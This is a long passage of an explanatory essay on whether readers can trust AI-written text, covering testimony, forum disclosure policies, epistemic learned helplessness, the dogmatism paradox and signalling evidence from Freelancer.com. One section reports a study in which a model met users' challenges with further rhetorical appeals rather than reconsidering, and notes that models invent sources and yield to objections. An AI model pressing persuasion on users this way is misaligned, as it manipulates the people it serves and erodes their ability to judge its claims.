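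Jennifer Lackey and others object that an eavesdropper who hears Sang-Hee through a wall learns about the store just as well as the person she is talking to, although she has assured the eavesdropper of nothing. Her assurance therefore doesn't seem to make the claim any more likely to be true. Unlike the eavesdropper, the person she told has a right to ask her how she knows and to complain if she was careless. That right matters, but having it is different from having better evidence.

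### Why text does not screen off thought

In 2025, a user called TsviBT made a related case in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The essay opens with the objection that if two people think in different ways but publish identical texts, the difference in their thinking can't matter to a reader who sees only the text.

TsviBT replies that the thinking behind a text affects how a reader should interpret it and what the reader can do next. Suppose two neighbours send you the same message recommending a builder. One has employed him twice, and the other copied the message from a chatbot. You can ask the first how the roof held up. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that a good argument screens off its author. His claim applies when the reader has the full argument and can check it, whereas a recommendation consists mostly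 of things the reader cannot check.

The rest of the argument is roughly that people can't verify most of what they hear, so they have to treat one another's statements as assertions. Someone who asserts a claim implies that they believe it for good reason, that it is relevant, and that they can explain it if asked. Readers roughly track how often each person is right, and may trust one friend about mathematics and another about emotions. A writer who blames a mistake on a chatbot is trying to keep it from counting against them.

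Readers also need to trace claims to their origin. In one of TsviBT's examples, David decides that a group should shun Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both heard these claims from Eve, David has only one witness, and he can find that out by asking them. Model text tends to consist of unsourced summaries of what people generally think, which look like agreement among many witnesses and give David nobody to ask.

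TsviBT then argues against posting a model's text. If it contains something surprising that the poster has not investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second claim is the weakest, because plenty of people who investigate well write badly. Hanania welcomed AI prose for this reason.

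Part of the essay rests on disputable claims about models. TsviBT says that a model has no mind carrying out investigations and won't correct itself. A commenter answered that GPT-5 did correct itself while working on a scientific task and could look up new information. TsviBT replied that the important kind of investigation produces new concepts, and that models did not do this. That reply was easier to defend in 2025, before Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But TsviBT adds that the conclusion would hold even if models had minds, because a model's text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it.

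### Texts that inform whoever wrote them

Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, the idea that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Readers can easily verify the number. The other post presents accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model produced both posts, the number would be just as valuable but the accounts would be worthless, whether or not readers could tell that a model wrote them.

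Most writing falls between these two. The commenter's example was a LessWrong post that a user called Buck had generated with Claude Opus 4.1 and edited substantially. The commenter worried about its first-person statements, such as a remark that spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager had been good for Buck, then found that Buck had published his original draft and that those statements appeared in it word for word. They were honest, and the commenter no longer knew whether to call the post generated. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more a person changes the model's text.

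Human writing can fail the same test. One LessWrong user thought that people are "terrible at testimony as well", and another said that even when a text is purely human, its author may not have thought through every sentence. A moderator agreed but said that the problem is much worse with models. People signed texts by human ghostwriters long before chatbots. A commenter on TsviBT's essay thought that passing off ghostwritten or AI text as one's own was bad manners because the signer takes responsibility for words they may hardly have read. The commenter also thought that ghostwriting had caused less trouble only because it cost more.

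### Trusting a model as an instrument

People trust a thermometer because it is accurate, though nobody vouches for its readings. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) also argues against trusting a model on that basis.

Pritchard separates trust in people from trust in objects. A parachute that fails disappoints you, but a person who lets you down has betrayed you. To be trustworthy in the personal sense, an informant must at least believe what they say. He borrows Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe what she taught. He holds that a generative model does not understand its own output, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve it, and is more like a thermometer than the teacher.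 He acknowledges that some researchers dispute the claim about understanding.

Trust in an object requires what Pritchard calls safety, meaning that the object could not easily fail. Safety is different from reliability. A parachute that nearly jams on every jump is unsafe even if it opens 99 per cent of the time. In his view, knowledge also requires safety. Someone who reads in a respected newspaper that their lottery ticket has lost knows that it has, but someone who infers this from the odds doesn't, because a few balls falling differently would have made the ticket a winner.

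Pritchard thinks models are generally reliable but unsafe, because they sometimes invent facts and sources and usually back down as soon as a user objects. A mistaken expert was at least trying to be right, and a liar would defend the lie. Pritchard takes backing down so quickly as a sign that an answer never had to be accurate to count as good.

The argument is weakest on whether readers should care about safety once they know the success rate. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve parachute to make failure harder, not because the main one is unreliable. But a reserve also makes failure rarer. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently, both fail once in 10,000. A newspaper may well misprint a lottery result more often than any given ticket wins, so reading the result, which gives knowledge, can be wrong more often than inferring from the odds that a ticket lost, which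 doesn't. A reader who wants the best estimate of whether a claim is true has reason to go by the error rate. Safety is more useful as a warning that an average can hide failures on particular topics, a problem readers also face when they judge a chatbot by the answers they can check.

Some of his evidence is also old. He describes models misreading pictures after changes too small for people to see, but the 2019 study he cites tested image classifiers, an earlier kind of system. His conclusion is narrower than his title, though. He denies only that someone can gain knowledge just by trusting a model, and accepts that a reader who checks its output can learn from it.

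### The reader's charity

The "principle of charity" is philosophers' term for the habit of interpreting people's words so that they make sense. In *Show Us the Prompts*, an August 2026 essay in Quillette, the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI prose exploits this habit. He had enjoyed AI-written poems and jokes, sometimes more because he knew AI had written them. But when he discovered that a model had written an essay meant to persuade him, he resented it and lost interest at once. One such essay, about Islam in France, had at first impressed him with its vivid prose.

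In a blog post with the same title, Boudry says that people have to read AI text carefully, sentence by sentence, before they realise there is "nobody home". They spot clumsy human writing sooner. He adapts a saying of Christopher Hitchens's: "What can be asserted without thought can be dismissed without thought." He also asks writers who see nothing wrong with using AI to publish their prompts, so that readers can see what each writer contributed.

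Philosophy readers on Daily Nous describe the same loss of confidence in difficult passages. One commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, used to look for a way to make sense of such passages because she assumed the author must have meant something. Now she sometimes finds that the text was nonsense from a model and feels annoyed at the wasted time. In *Writing That is Language Now?*, Feucht describes a technical paper whose introduction had plain language, italicised key terms and a bold heading pointing to the key idea, but Feucht could not tell what problem the idea was meant to solve. Feucht knew nothing about the field and compares reading the paper to reading technical papers as an undergraduate. Charity is hard to give up because a reader outside a field can't easily distinguish an empty paper from one that is too advanced.

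Some of this is arithmetic. Suppose a passage takes 20 minutes to work out, and understanding it would be worth 30 minutes of the reader's time. If it has a 95 per cent chance of making sense, the expected benefit is 28.5 minutes and the effort is worthwhile. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected benefit is 15 minutes and the reader should stop. The break-even chance is two in three. On this account, charity depends on how often a source makes sense, so readers should extend it to models that make sense more often than that.

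TsviBT gives a reason that the arithmetic leaves out. When a person struggles to express something true and gets it literally wrong, a reader may still work out what they meant, perhaps by asking. If nobody meant anything, there is no intended meaning to recover. But many AI-written texts have a person with an idea behind them. Kenny Easwaran, who edits a philosophy journal, said on Daily Nous that submissions he suspected of being AI-written often contained an interesting idea. He had been sending substantial comments on some of them, pointing out formal notation that was set up but never used, or arguments that were promised but never given. He expected to stop doing this for one common type of paper, which argues that an AI cannot know or testify to anything.

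### Writing that nobody bothered to write

In February 2026 a pseudonymous developer argued in a blog post called "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read") that nobody has any reason to read a text that its supposed author "couldn't be bothered to write". The education writer Leon Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces the phrase to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. People use the older "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read) to complain that a text takes too much of the reader's time. Furze takes "ai;dr" as a complaint that nobody put in the effort to write the text, so readers have no obligation to read it.

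Oxide, an American computer company, makes a fuller version of the argument in its public guidance to staff on language models. Writing normally takes more work than reading, so readers who struggle with an idea can assume the writer understands it, and they make an effort to understand it too. If a model wrote the prose, the person who sent it may not even have read it. Oxide therefore generally advises its staff not to write with models, though it encourages other uses.

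The argument is strongest as a point about fairness. If a writer saves an hour by leaving a text vague, and each of 1,000 readers loses one minute, the readers lose nearly 17 hours in total. But that loss depends on how clear the text is, not on who wrote it, and a muddled essay that took a day to write wastes just as much of their time. Effort also doesn't always show. Furze describes an author who feeds a model their own notes, discards many of its suggestions and rewrites the piece until it sounds like their usual work. Readers see none of that work. He compares this to an experiment by Elizabeth Newton in which people tapped out well-known tunes. The tappers expected half of their listeners to recognise the tune, but listeners did so in only 3 of 120 attempts.

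Readers who refuse AI-written texts can also miss something. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge published an AI-written post and revealed its origin afterwards. One reader had gained some insight from the post and would probably have skipped it if it had been labelled as AI-written.

### LessWrong's rule

In 2026 LessWrong turned TsviBT's argument into a site policy. The old guideline asked people who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words. It also told them to include only what they had verified and understood, and to avoid the usual style of an AI assistant. Moderators found that the ban on this style amounted to a ban on AI prose, and they enforced it fairly consistently on new users but inconsistently on established ones.

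Under the new policy, authors must put "LLM output" in marked blocks that name the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It excludes text that a model only lightly edited, code, and facts or arguments that a person found with a model's help and put into their own words. Software rejects posts with too much unmarked text that looks AI-written. The moderators think the case for the policy holds even if models have thoughts of their own. They don't want a reader who asks why the author is so confident of a claim to hear that the author didn't write that sentence and isn't actually confident.

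Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover him. He dictates rough drafts, has Google's Gemini model turn them into prose in his style, and edits the result. He thought a label would lead readers to dismiss popular posts as slop, and suggested stating that he stood by the content as much as if he had written it himself. A moderator replied that people can't be trusted to judge this, and that even some highly rated users got it wrong. But the moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine, since the detection software had scored them at zero and he could defend their content.

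That answer is sensible but doesn't fit the written rule well. The rule classifies a text by how someone made it, while the moderators cleared Nanda's posts based on how they read and whether he could answer for them. Another user, who had defended the same dictation method, later found the cleaned-up transcripts useless and began rewriting everything by hand, because the dictation lacked the detail to explain complicated ideas.

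The EA Forum (2026), a site for people interested in doing good effectively, tried relying on authors' own statements about their use of AI. Some users disclosed AI use when they didn't need to, while some low-effort AI posts opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. In July the site began automatically labelling posts based on their AI-detector scores. If promising to stand by a text takes no effort and carries no risk, careless people will do it too.

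### Answering for a text one did not write

The main reply to the case against AI prose, which Nanda's suggestion points to, is that a person can take responsibility for words they didn't write. A minister who reads out a civil servant's statement is answerable for it, and so is a company director who signs a report written by staff. The assurance view seems to allow this, because it requires the speaker to accept responsibility for a claim, not to have chosen every word. MBW, a commenter on Daily Nous, proposed that authors own their work and its flaws. In that case, disclosing AI use would matter about as much as disclosing which word processor they used.

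Signing is worth something only if the signer knows enough to answer questions. Boudry's university rector gave a speech written by ChatGPT in which three of the four quotations were invented, including a remark Einstein supposedly made in Paris in 1929. She was accountable in that the embarrassment fell on her, but that didn't make the speech more accurate. Readers will also find an invented quotation much more easily than a claim the signer never thought about.

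In August 2026, the philosophy journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The journal listed him as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments. Readers could send objections to someone who had thought about the argument.

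Later that month the journal prohibited AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the journal explained in its new policy that journals both spread knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. This is a reason to care who wrote a paper when hiring someone, but not a reason for a reader to doubt Goldstein's article.

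An argument on the blog Inframethodology does concern readers. Its author told Kodsi that scholars publish so that specialists can correct them, and thinks that writing prepares scholars for this. Scholars who write their own paragraphs work out how their claims support one another, so when a critic refutes one claim, they know which others to change. Someone who approved a model's paragraphs may be willing to hear the criticism but less able to use it. When Kodsi pointed out that assistants and editors already shape academic work, the blogger replied that researchers caught in scandals often blame their assistants and co-authors. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the blogger's experience of teaching academic writing, with no comparison of how well the two kinds of author respond to criticism.

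A writer who keeps to one pseudonym can answer for a text without giving a legal name, because they can still take questions and build up a record. One LessWrong user proposed extending this to models by giving them their own accounts, where they could gain or lose standing for what they post. Readers could then question a model and judge its record. By TsviBT's reasoning, a person who copied the model's posts and signed them would still be misleading readers about whose claims they were.

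## The case for ignoring arguments one cannot check

A reader who can't check an argument, and has nobody to question about it, can still choose not to be persuaded by it. Most teaching about reasoning treats this as a fault. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), after a friend in business complained that he couldn't find job applicants who would believe a conclusion once someone had proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that the skill of believing proven conclusions would harm most people.

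### Reading rival histories

When Alexander was young, he read pseudohistory, including *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been foolish enough to accept Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

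He escaped by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike all at once. Some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he chose to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

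He named this attitude after learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated failure. He applies it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks people with little education should apply it much more widely, because otherwise any politician or dishonest businessman could talk them into anything. Good doctors similarly ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated and combined them, because many turn out to be wrong.

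### How easily a reader is convinced

Alexander argues from likelihood ratios. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the ratio is 1, and a reader who finds an argument convincing should not change their opinion.

Most readers are probably a little better than that. Suppose, for simplicity, that true claims come with sound arguments and false claims with unsound ones, and that a reader is convinced by 80 per cent of the sound arguments and 60 per cent of the unsound ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. A reader who gave the unsigned essay on the medicine a 5 per cent chance of being right should raise that to about 6.6 per cent after being convinced by it. Reaching even odds from 5 per cent would take eleven independent arguments of this strength.

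Suppose a reader who cannot check the arguments meets 1,000 unorthodox claims, of which 100 are true, and finds the arguments convincing for 80 of the true claims and 540 of the false ones. A convincing argument should then raise the reader's estimate that a claim is true only from 10 to 13 per cent, but people seldom adjust their beliefs by so little. A reader who believes every claim that comes with a convincing argument will judge 440 of the 1,000 correctly, while one who ignores the arguments and rejects every claim will judge 900 correctly. A reader who made the small adjustment would also reject every claim, so studying the arguments would change no verdict. Rejecting every claim does mean missing all 100 true ones.

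Readers can use Alexander's method to estimate how often false theories convince them. If four incompatible theories each convince the same reader, at least three of those theories are false.

### When the writer can keep trying

The figures so far assume one argument per claim. Suppose instead that an advocate writes ten independent unsound arguments and shows them all to the reader who accepts 60 per cent of unsound arguments. The chance that the reader rejects all ten is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000, so at least one will almost certainly convince the reader. Ten sound arguments for a true claim would almost certainly do the same, so being convinced by at least one of the ten is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

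The table compares this reader with a careful one, who also accepts 80 per cent of sound arguments but only 5 per cent of unsound ones. It shows the chance that at least one unsound argument convinces each reader, and the likelihood ratio of being convinced when advocates of true claims draft as many arguments as advocates of false ones.

| Arguments drafted | Easily convinced reader | Careful reader |
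|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% (ratio 1.33) | 5% (ratio 16) |
| 10 | over 99.9% (ratio 1.00) | 40% (ratio 2.5) |
| 100 | nearly 100% (ratio 1.00) | 99.4% (ratio 1.01) |

Drafting a hundred polished arguments used to take months, and a language model can now do it in an afternoon. This extends Alexander's problem to readers who used to be good judges. Real drafts are not fully independent, since someone who rejects one version of an argument will probably reject a close variant. An advocate would therefore need more drafts than the table suggests.

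A reader who saw all the drafts could still learn something by counting how many were convincing. For the easily convinced reader, eight convincing drafts out of ten would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the claim, and six would give about 0.35, which counts against it. But an advocate can try the drafts on other people and publish only the most convincing one. Social media can have the same effect without anyone planning it, because people share the versions that persuade them.

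Objecting to a chatbot's argument can also prompt more attempts to persuade. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's analysis, it responded with further appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. A consultant who gave in after the fourth reply had much less reason to believe the analysis than one who was convinced by the first.

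The blog post *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* makes the opposing case. For many false claims, even a clever person with ordinary resources can't produce a convincing argument, so the existence of one is some evidence of truth. This is right about everyday matters, where hardly anyone accepts 60 per cent of unsound arguments. A convincing argument is weaker evidence when the arguer has more than ordinary resources. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* gives the useful rule that an argument should raise your confidence only if it is better than you expected from that arguer. Readers should now expect a competent case for almost anything, so a competent case should change their confidence very little.

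*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. Being persuaded of a conclusion would then give people little reason to think it true, which would weaken any belief they had formed through argument. This worry depends on both forecasts, but the argument about many drafts depends on neither, because it requires only that writers can easily try again. In *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), McKenna thinks some fears about persuasive AI are overblown, but worries that a few powerful actors could come to supply most of the arguments used in public debate.

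### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

Alexander's reader keeps an old opinion because the argument is weak evidence. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), which he summarised in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024). He holds that a reader can know an argument is misleading without any idea what is wrong with it.

Fantl counts people as open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to become less confident in their own view when they have spent time on the argument, every step seems compelling and they can't find a flaw. Being willing to keep thinking about it is not enough, since someone could spend a lifetime studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without ever doubting that things move.

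His case against always being open-minded has three steps:

1. People can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even when they face an argument against it that they can't fault.
2. People should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink it.
3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

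Suppose you know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he shot President Kennedy. Then you also know that any argument for a conspiracy is misleading, so it should not reduce your confidence. Fantl means this to apply to disputed subjects such as vaccines, global warming and the existence of God.

He adds that amateurs are sometimes better protected than experts, because an amateur who finds an argument flawless can reason that it was bound to look that way to someone who doesn't understand the subject. The figures above support this. Suppose an amateur and a specialist are both 95 per cent sure that the medicine works, and both find the essay convincing. If the amateur is the easily convinced reader and the specialist is the careful one, the amateur's confidence should fall to about 93 per cent and the specialist's to about 54. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objects that amateurs should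 do what an expert in their position would do, and lower their confidence. Fantl replies that they should lower it if they learn that an expert failed to find a flaw, because that is further evidence.

However, the arithmetic supports a small reduction in the amateur's confidence. Fantl's argument supports none, because his first step assumes the reader already knows the claim is true.

### The dogmatism paradox

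Most philosophers have tried to avoid Fantl's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces the argument for it to a 1972 lecture by Saul Kripke, which Gilbert Harman passed on in a book the following year. The argument is that if I know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and I should disregard evidence I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it. Each step looks plausible, but together they would let people ignore anything that contradicted them.

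Suppose I know my car is in the car park, and my reliable colleague Doug tells me he saw a car just like it being towed. This reasoning would let me dismiss his report, then a phone call from the towing company, and finally the empty space where I left the car.

Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I knew where my car was before Doug spoke, but I may not know afterwards, and then I can no longer call his report misleading. Most epistemologists accepted this, but it leaves two gaps. First, Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could take steps to avoid the evidence before it arrived. Second, some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. If I know that a coin is fair, a short run of heads doesn't change that, but it still seems dogmatic to give the run no weight. Fantl's amateur is in much the same position, because the argument is only weak evidence for someone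 who can't judge it.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person making a decision can expect to do at least as well by first looking at evidence that takes no time or effort to get. His proof does not rule out ignoring arguments, because reading them takes time and because it assumes a person who gives the evidence its proper weight. The reader who believed every convincing argument was right about 440 claims, but would have been right about 900 without looking at the arguments.

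In *“Dogmatism” and Dogmatism*, John Biro (2022) objects that nobody can follow a rule that begins "if you know", because people can act only on what they think they know. Fantl answers that any true conditional can be misapplied in this way. For example, it is safe to pull the trigger if the gun is empty, even though people have died because someone wrongly thought a gun was empty. He admits that his book says little about how to tell when you know something, which a reader facing a persuasive essay needs to be able to do.

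Biro advises looking at the kind of evidence and where it came from. You can disbelieve your eyes when a magician pulls a rabbit out of an empty hat, but not when you find someone in your kitchen after locking the doors. Similarly, it is worth looking for the car if Doug is usually reliable, but not if he likes practical jokes. A reader cannot judge the reliability of an unsigned text's author in this way.

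### Critical ignoring

Psychologists and education researchers have turned a similar idea into practical advice. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (2022), Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues argue that schools should teach people what to ignore as well as how to read closely. Someone who studies a worthless page carefully has given it the attention its makers wanted. Sam Wineburg had also written in Nieman Lab's *To navigate all the junk on the internet* (2021) that the wisest response to an unfamiliar site is often to ignore it.

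They recommend three habits:

- **Self-nudging** means arranging one's devices to remove temptation, for example by setting time limits on social media. In one study, people whom researchers paid to deactivate Facebook for a month gained about an hour a day, but knew slightly less about political news.
- **Lateral reading** means leaving a page to find out what others say about its source before reading it closely. Professional fact-checkers who did this needed only seconds to judge a site.
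- **Not feeding the trolls** means refusing to argue with people who want attention, and reporting them to the platform if necessary.

A lateral reader of the essay on the medicine would find no author to look up, but could search for its main claim and see whether any medical body had reviewed the trials. If nothing turned up, the reader would close the page. This is milder than Alexander's policy, because the reader makes a quick check before ignoring anything. Lateral reading also requires some knowledge. Kozyreva and her co-authors concede in Nieman Lab's *What’s the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?* (2022) that people must recognise the warning signs of an untrustworthy source before they can know what to ignore.

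Lateral reading also takes willpower. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for academic librarians, accepts that it can work but points out that students have to remember to do it in the moment, despite their habits and the appeal of people they like to follow. It proposes that librarians help students choose better sources in advance. A student who does this still relies on reputation, but has to judge it only once for each source.

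### False beliefs get the same protection

People who adopt a policy of not being persuaded keep whatever beliefs they had before. Someone who grew up believing in astrology and adopted Alexander's policy would keep believing in it. Alexander saw this, remarking that in some circles the idea that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

One reader of Alexander's essay objected that judging odd claims was not very hard. This reader would check Wikipedia and read one scholarly paper, then several more if the question was still open and interesting. Even a non-biologist can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000. Another reader replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as sure of themselves and thought global warming was a hoax. A third had found that reading enough replies and counter-replies about creationism makes it clear who is right. Alexander thought creationism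 was a special case, because biologists have answered it point by point, whereas historians rarely answer pseudohistorians. If so, a reader's chance of sorting out a dispute depends heavily on whether specialists have joined it.

Alexander also conceded that only people without this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. He still thought that making the average person easier to persuade would create many more homeopaths and terrorists than good thinkers. Neither he nor his critics had figures for this.

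### Whose consensus

Alexander deferred to the professors, and one commenter asked how anyone knows which guru is the right one. Goldman's novice has the same difficulty in choosing between two experts. The difficulty was small in Velikovsky's case, since nearly all the archaeologists were on one side, but Alexander found nutrition much harder. In a passage he cut when he reposted the essay on Slate Star Codex, he called the book *Good Calories, Bad Calories* terrifying, because it made a strong case that the medical establishment could be very wrong and he had no good standard for deciding whether to believe it.

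Established experts have also been wrong. A law student who had been researching eugenics commented on the repost that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. A citizen who distrusted clever arguments might have sided with Butler, but deferring to respected authorities would probably have meant accepting sterilisation.

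Neil Levy doubts that novices can resolve disputes between experts, but he argues in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* that people who can't assess the evidence should still defer to settled expert opinion. People disagree, though, about what the experts have settled. According to The New Atlantis, people's beliefs about what most scientists think on climate change, gun regulation and nuclear waste correlate strongly with their cultural values. Two readers could therefore sincerely follow Levy's advice and reach opposite conclusions.

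In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer says he thinks that accepting the experts' conclusion and giving up on the question are both usually better than evaluating the arguments yourself. The economist David Friedman disagrees in *Me vs Huemer* and defends looking at the arguments oneself. Huemer's claim allows for people who are unusually good at evaluating arguments, though they would need some evidence that they are, such as a record of being right on questions that were later settled. Giving up works well for a reader who is merely curious about the Bronze Age, but a patient who is already taking a medicine has to decide whether to continue, and would do better to ask a doctor than to act on an essay about it.

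## What good writing signals now that it is cheap

Readers who can't check an argument still notice how well it is written. Before language models, clear prose in a field's own idiom was some evidence that the writer knew the field. Magnus called this way of judging a text "plausibility of style". How strong the evidence is depends on how much effort different people need to write such prose, and economists have a simple model of this.

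### A cost that only some people will pay

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that employers can learn something about a worker from their education even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as able people find education easier to get than others do. Economists call such a visible feature a signal. A polished text can work the same way.

Suppose a polished text brings its writer a reward worth 10, in attention, money or standing, and an unpolished one brings nothing. On the same scale, the time and effort needed to write a polished text amount to 4 for a capable writer and 15 for a weak writer, who has to learn the subject first. Then a tool reduces the time and effort to 1 for both.

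| Writer | Cost by hand | Net gain by hand | Cost with the tool | Net gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Weak | 15 | −5 | 1 | 9 |

When everyone writes by hand, only capable writers find it worth the effort to polish their text. If 300 of every 1,000 writers are capable, readers see 300 polished texts and can trust that a capable person wrote each one. With a writing tool, all 1,000 writers produce polished texts, and the chance that a capable person wrote any one of them is 30 per cent. This is the base rate, the share of capable writers in the whole group, which readers knew before reading anything. Readers also have more than three times as many polished texts to read.

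Polish signals ability only if the reward is worth the effort for capable writers but not for weak ones. If polish took everyone 8 units of effort and the reward were worth more than that, everyone would polish their writing and readers would learn nothing from it. A tool that cut the effort to 1 for capable writers and only to 11 for weak ones would leave the signal intact, as long as the reward stayed between those two numbers.

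Real tools spread gradually. If a quarter of the weak writers use the tool, readers see 475 polished texts, and capable people wrote 63 per cent of them. If half of the weak writers use it, that share falls to 46 per cent. The first users therefore do the most to weaken polish as a sign of ability.

Readers will presumably adjust. If only three in ten polished texts come from capable writers, readers may value each one at 3 instead of 10. But polishing takes effort worth only 1 on the same scale, so writers still gain from it as long as readers ignore everything unpolished. Everyone therefore keeps polishing, although readers no longer learn anything from it.

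### Proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect in a real market. On Freelancer.com, employers post small digital jobs, and freelancers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. In April 2023, the site gave paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. The researchers could tell from the site's records who had used the button, but employers could not see this.

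They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and their application. About 30 per cent of applications had no usable time, probably because those workers reached the posts through other software. For the rest, the time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

To measure the signal, they had Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the task's complexity. The other four were general, such as clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring scores counted double, but they set them to zero if the worker had copied almost the whole proposal from another of their own. Totals ranged from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers'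 scores differed from each other.

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months from late March 2024. A "typical step" is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much applicants differ.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 if the worker used the site's AI tool) |
| Change in score when a worker spends twice as long | up 0.6 | down 0.7 with the AI tool, up 0.8 without it |
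| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a typical step up in score | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut that would help as much as a typical step up in reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

Employers can't see how long a worker spends on an application. Before ChatGPT, a high-scoring proposal was a sign that the worker had taken some time over it. That was useful because workers who took longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They still were in 2024, but employers could no longer tell from the proposal who had taken longer.

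Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longest had the lowest scores. The simple model doesn't predict this, only that the signal should become worthless. A likely explanation is that the tool's unedited output scored very well, and workers who spent time editing it removed some of what the rubric rewards. A language model may also score other models' prose generously, though Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern with three simpler measures of how closely a proposal matches the job post.

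The proposals' scores were more spread out in 2024 than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they had mostly stopped caring about the difference.

Even before ChatGPT, employers paid extra for signs that a worker had read their particular job post, but not for good grammar or a professional tone. A worker could perfect one general proposal and send it to a hundred employers, so its polish was weak evidence that the worker had read any one post. In the unsigned essay on the medicine, the equivalent sign would be a passage on the details of a particular trial, but language models can now produce that easily too.

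### Who gets hired without the signal

The market may have changed for other reasons after 2022, so Galdin and Silbert modeled it using only data from before ChatGPT. In the model, workers choose a price and how much effort to put into a proposal, and effort is easier for able workers. Employers see the price, the proposal and the worker's public record, but not the worker's ability. They then removed the proposals from the model and recalculated who would be hired.

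Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average pay fell by 5 per cent. Employers ended up about as well off as before, because they hired weaker workers at lower pay.

Part of the reason is that public records were a poor substitute. Features employers could see, such as reputation and country, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to need slightly higher pay, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price.

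The simulation removes the signal completely, while real employers in 2024 still gave it some weight, so the actual effect on hiring was probably smaller. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop. But the lowest bidder won 16 per cent of filled jobs, down from 24 per cent, so employers don't seem to have come to depend on price. The number of applicants per job had more than doubled, which could explain some of this.

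These proposals were also very short. A 3,000-word essay gives its writer many more chances to show knowledge or ignorance, so it may keep more of its value as a signal.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

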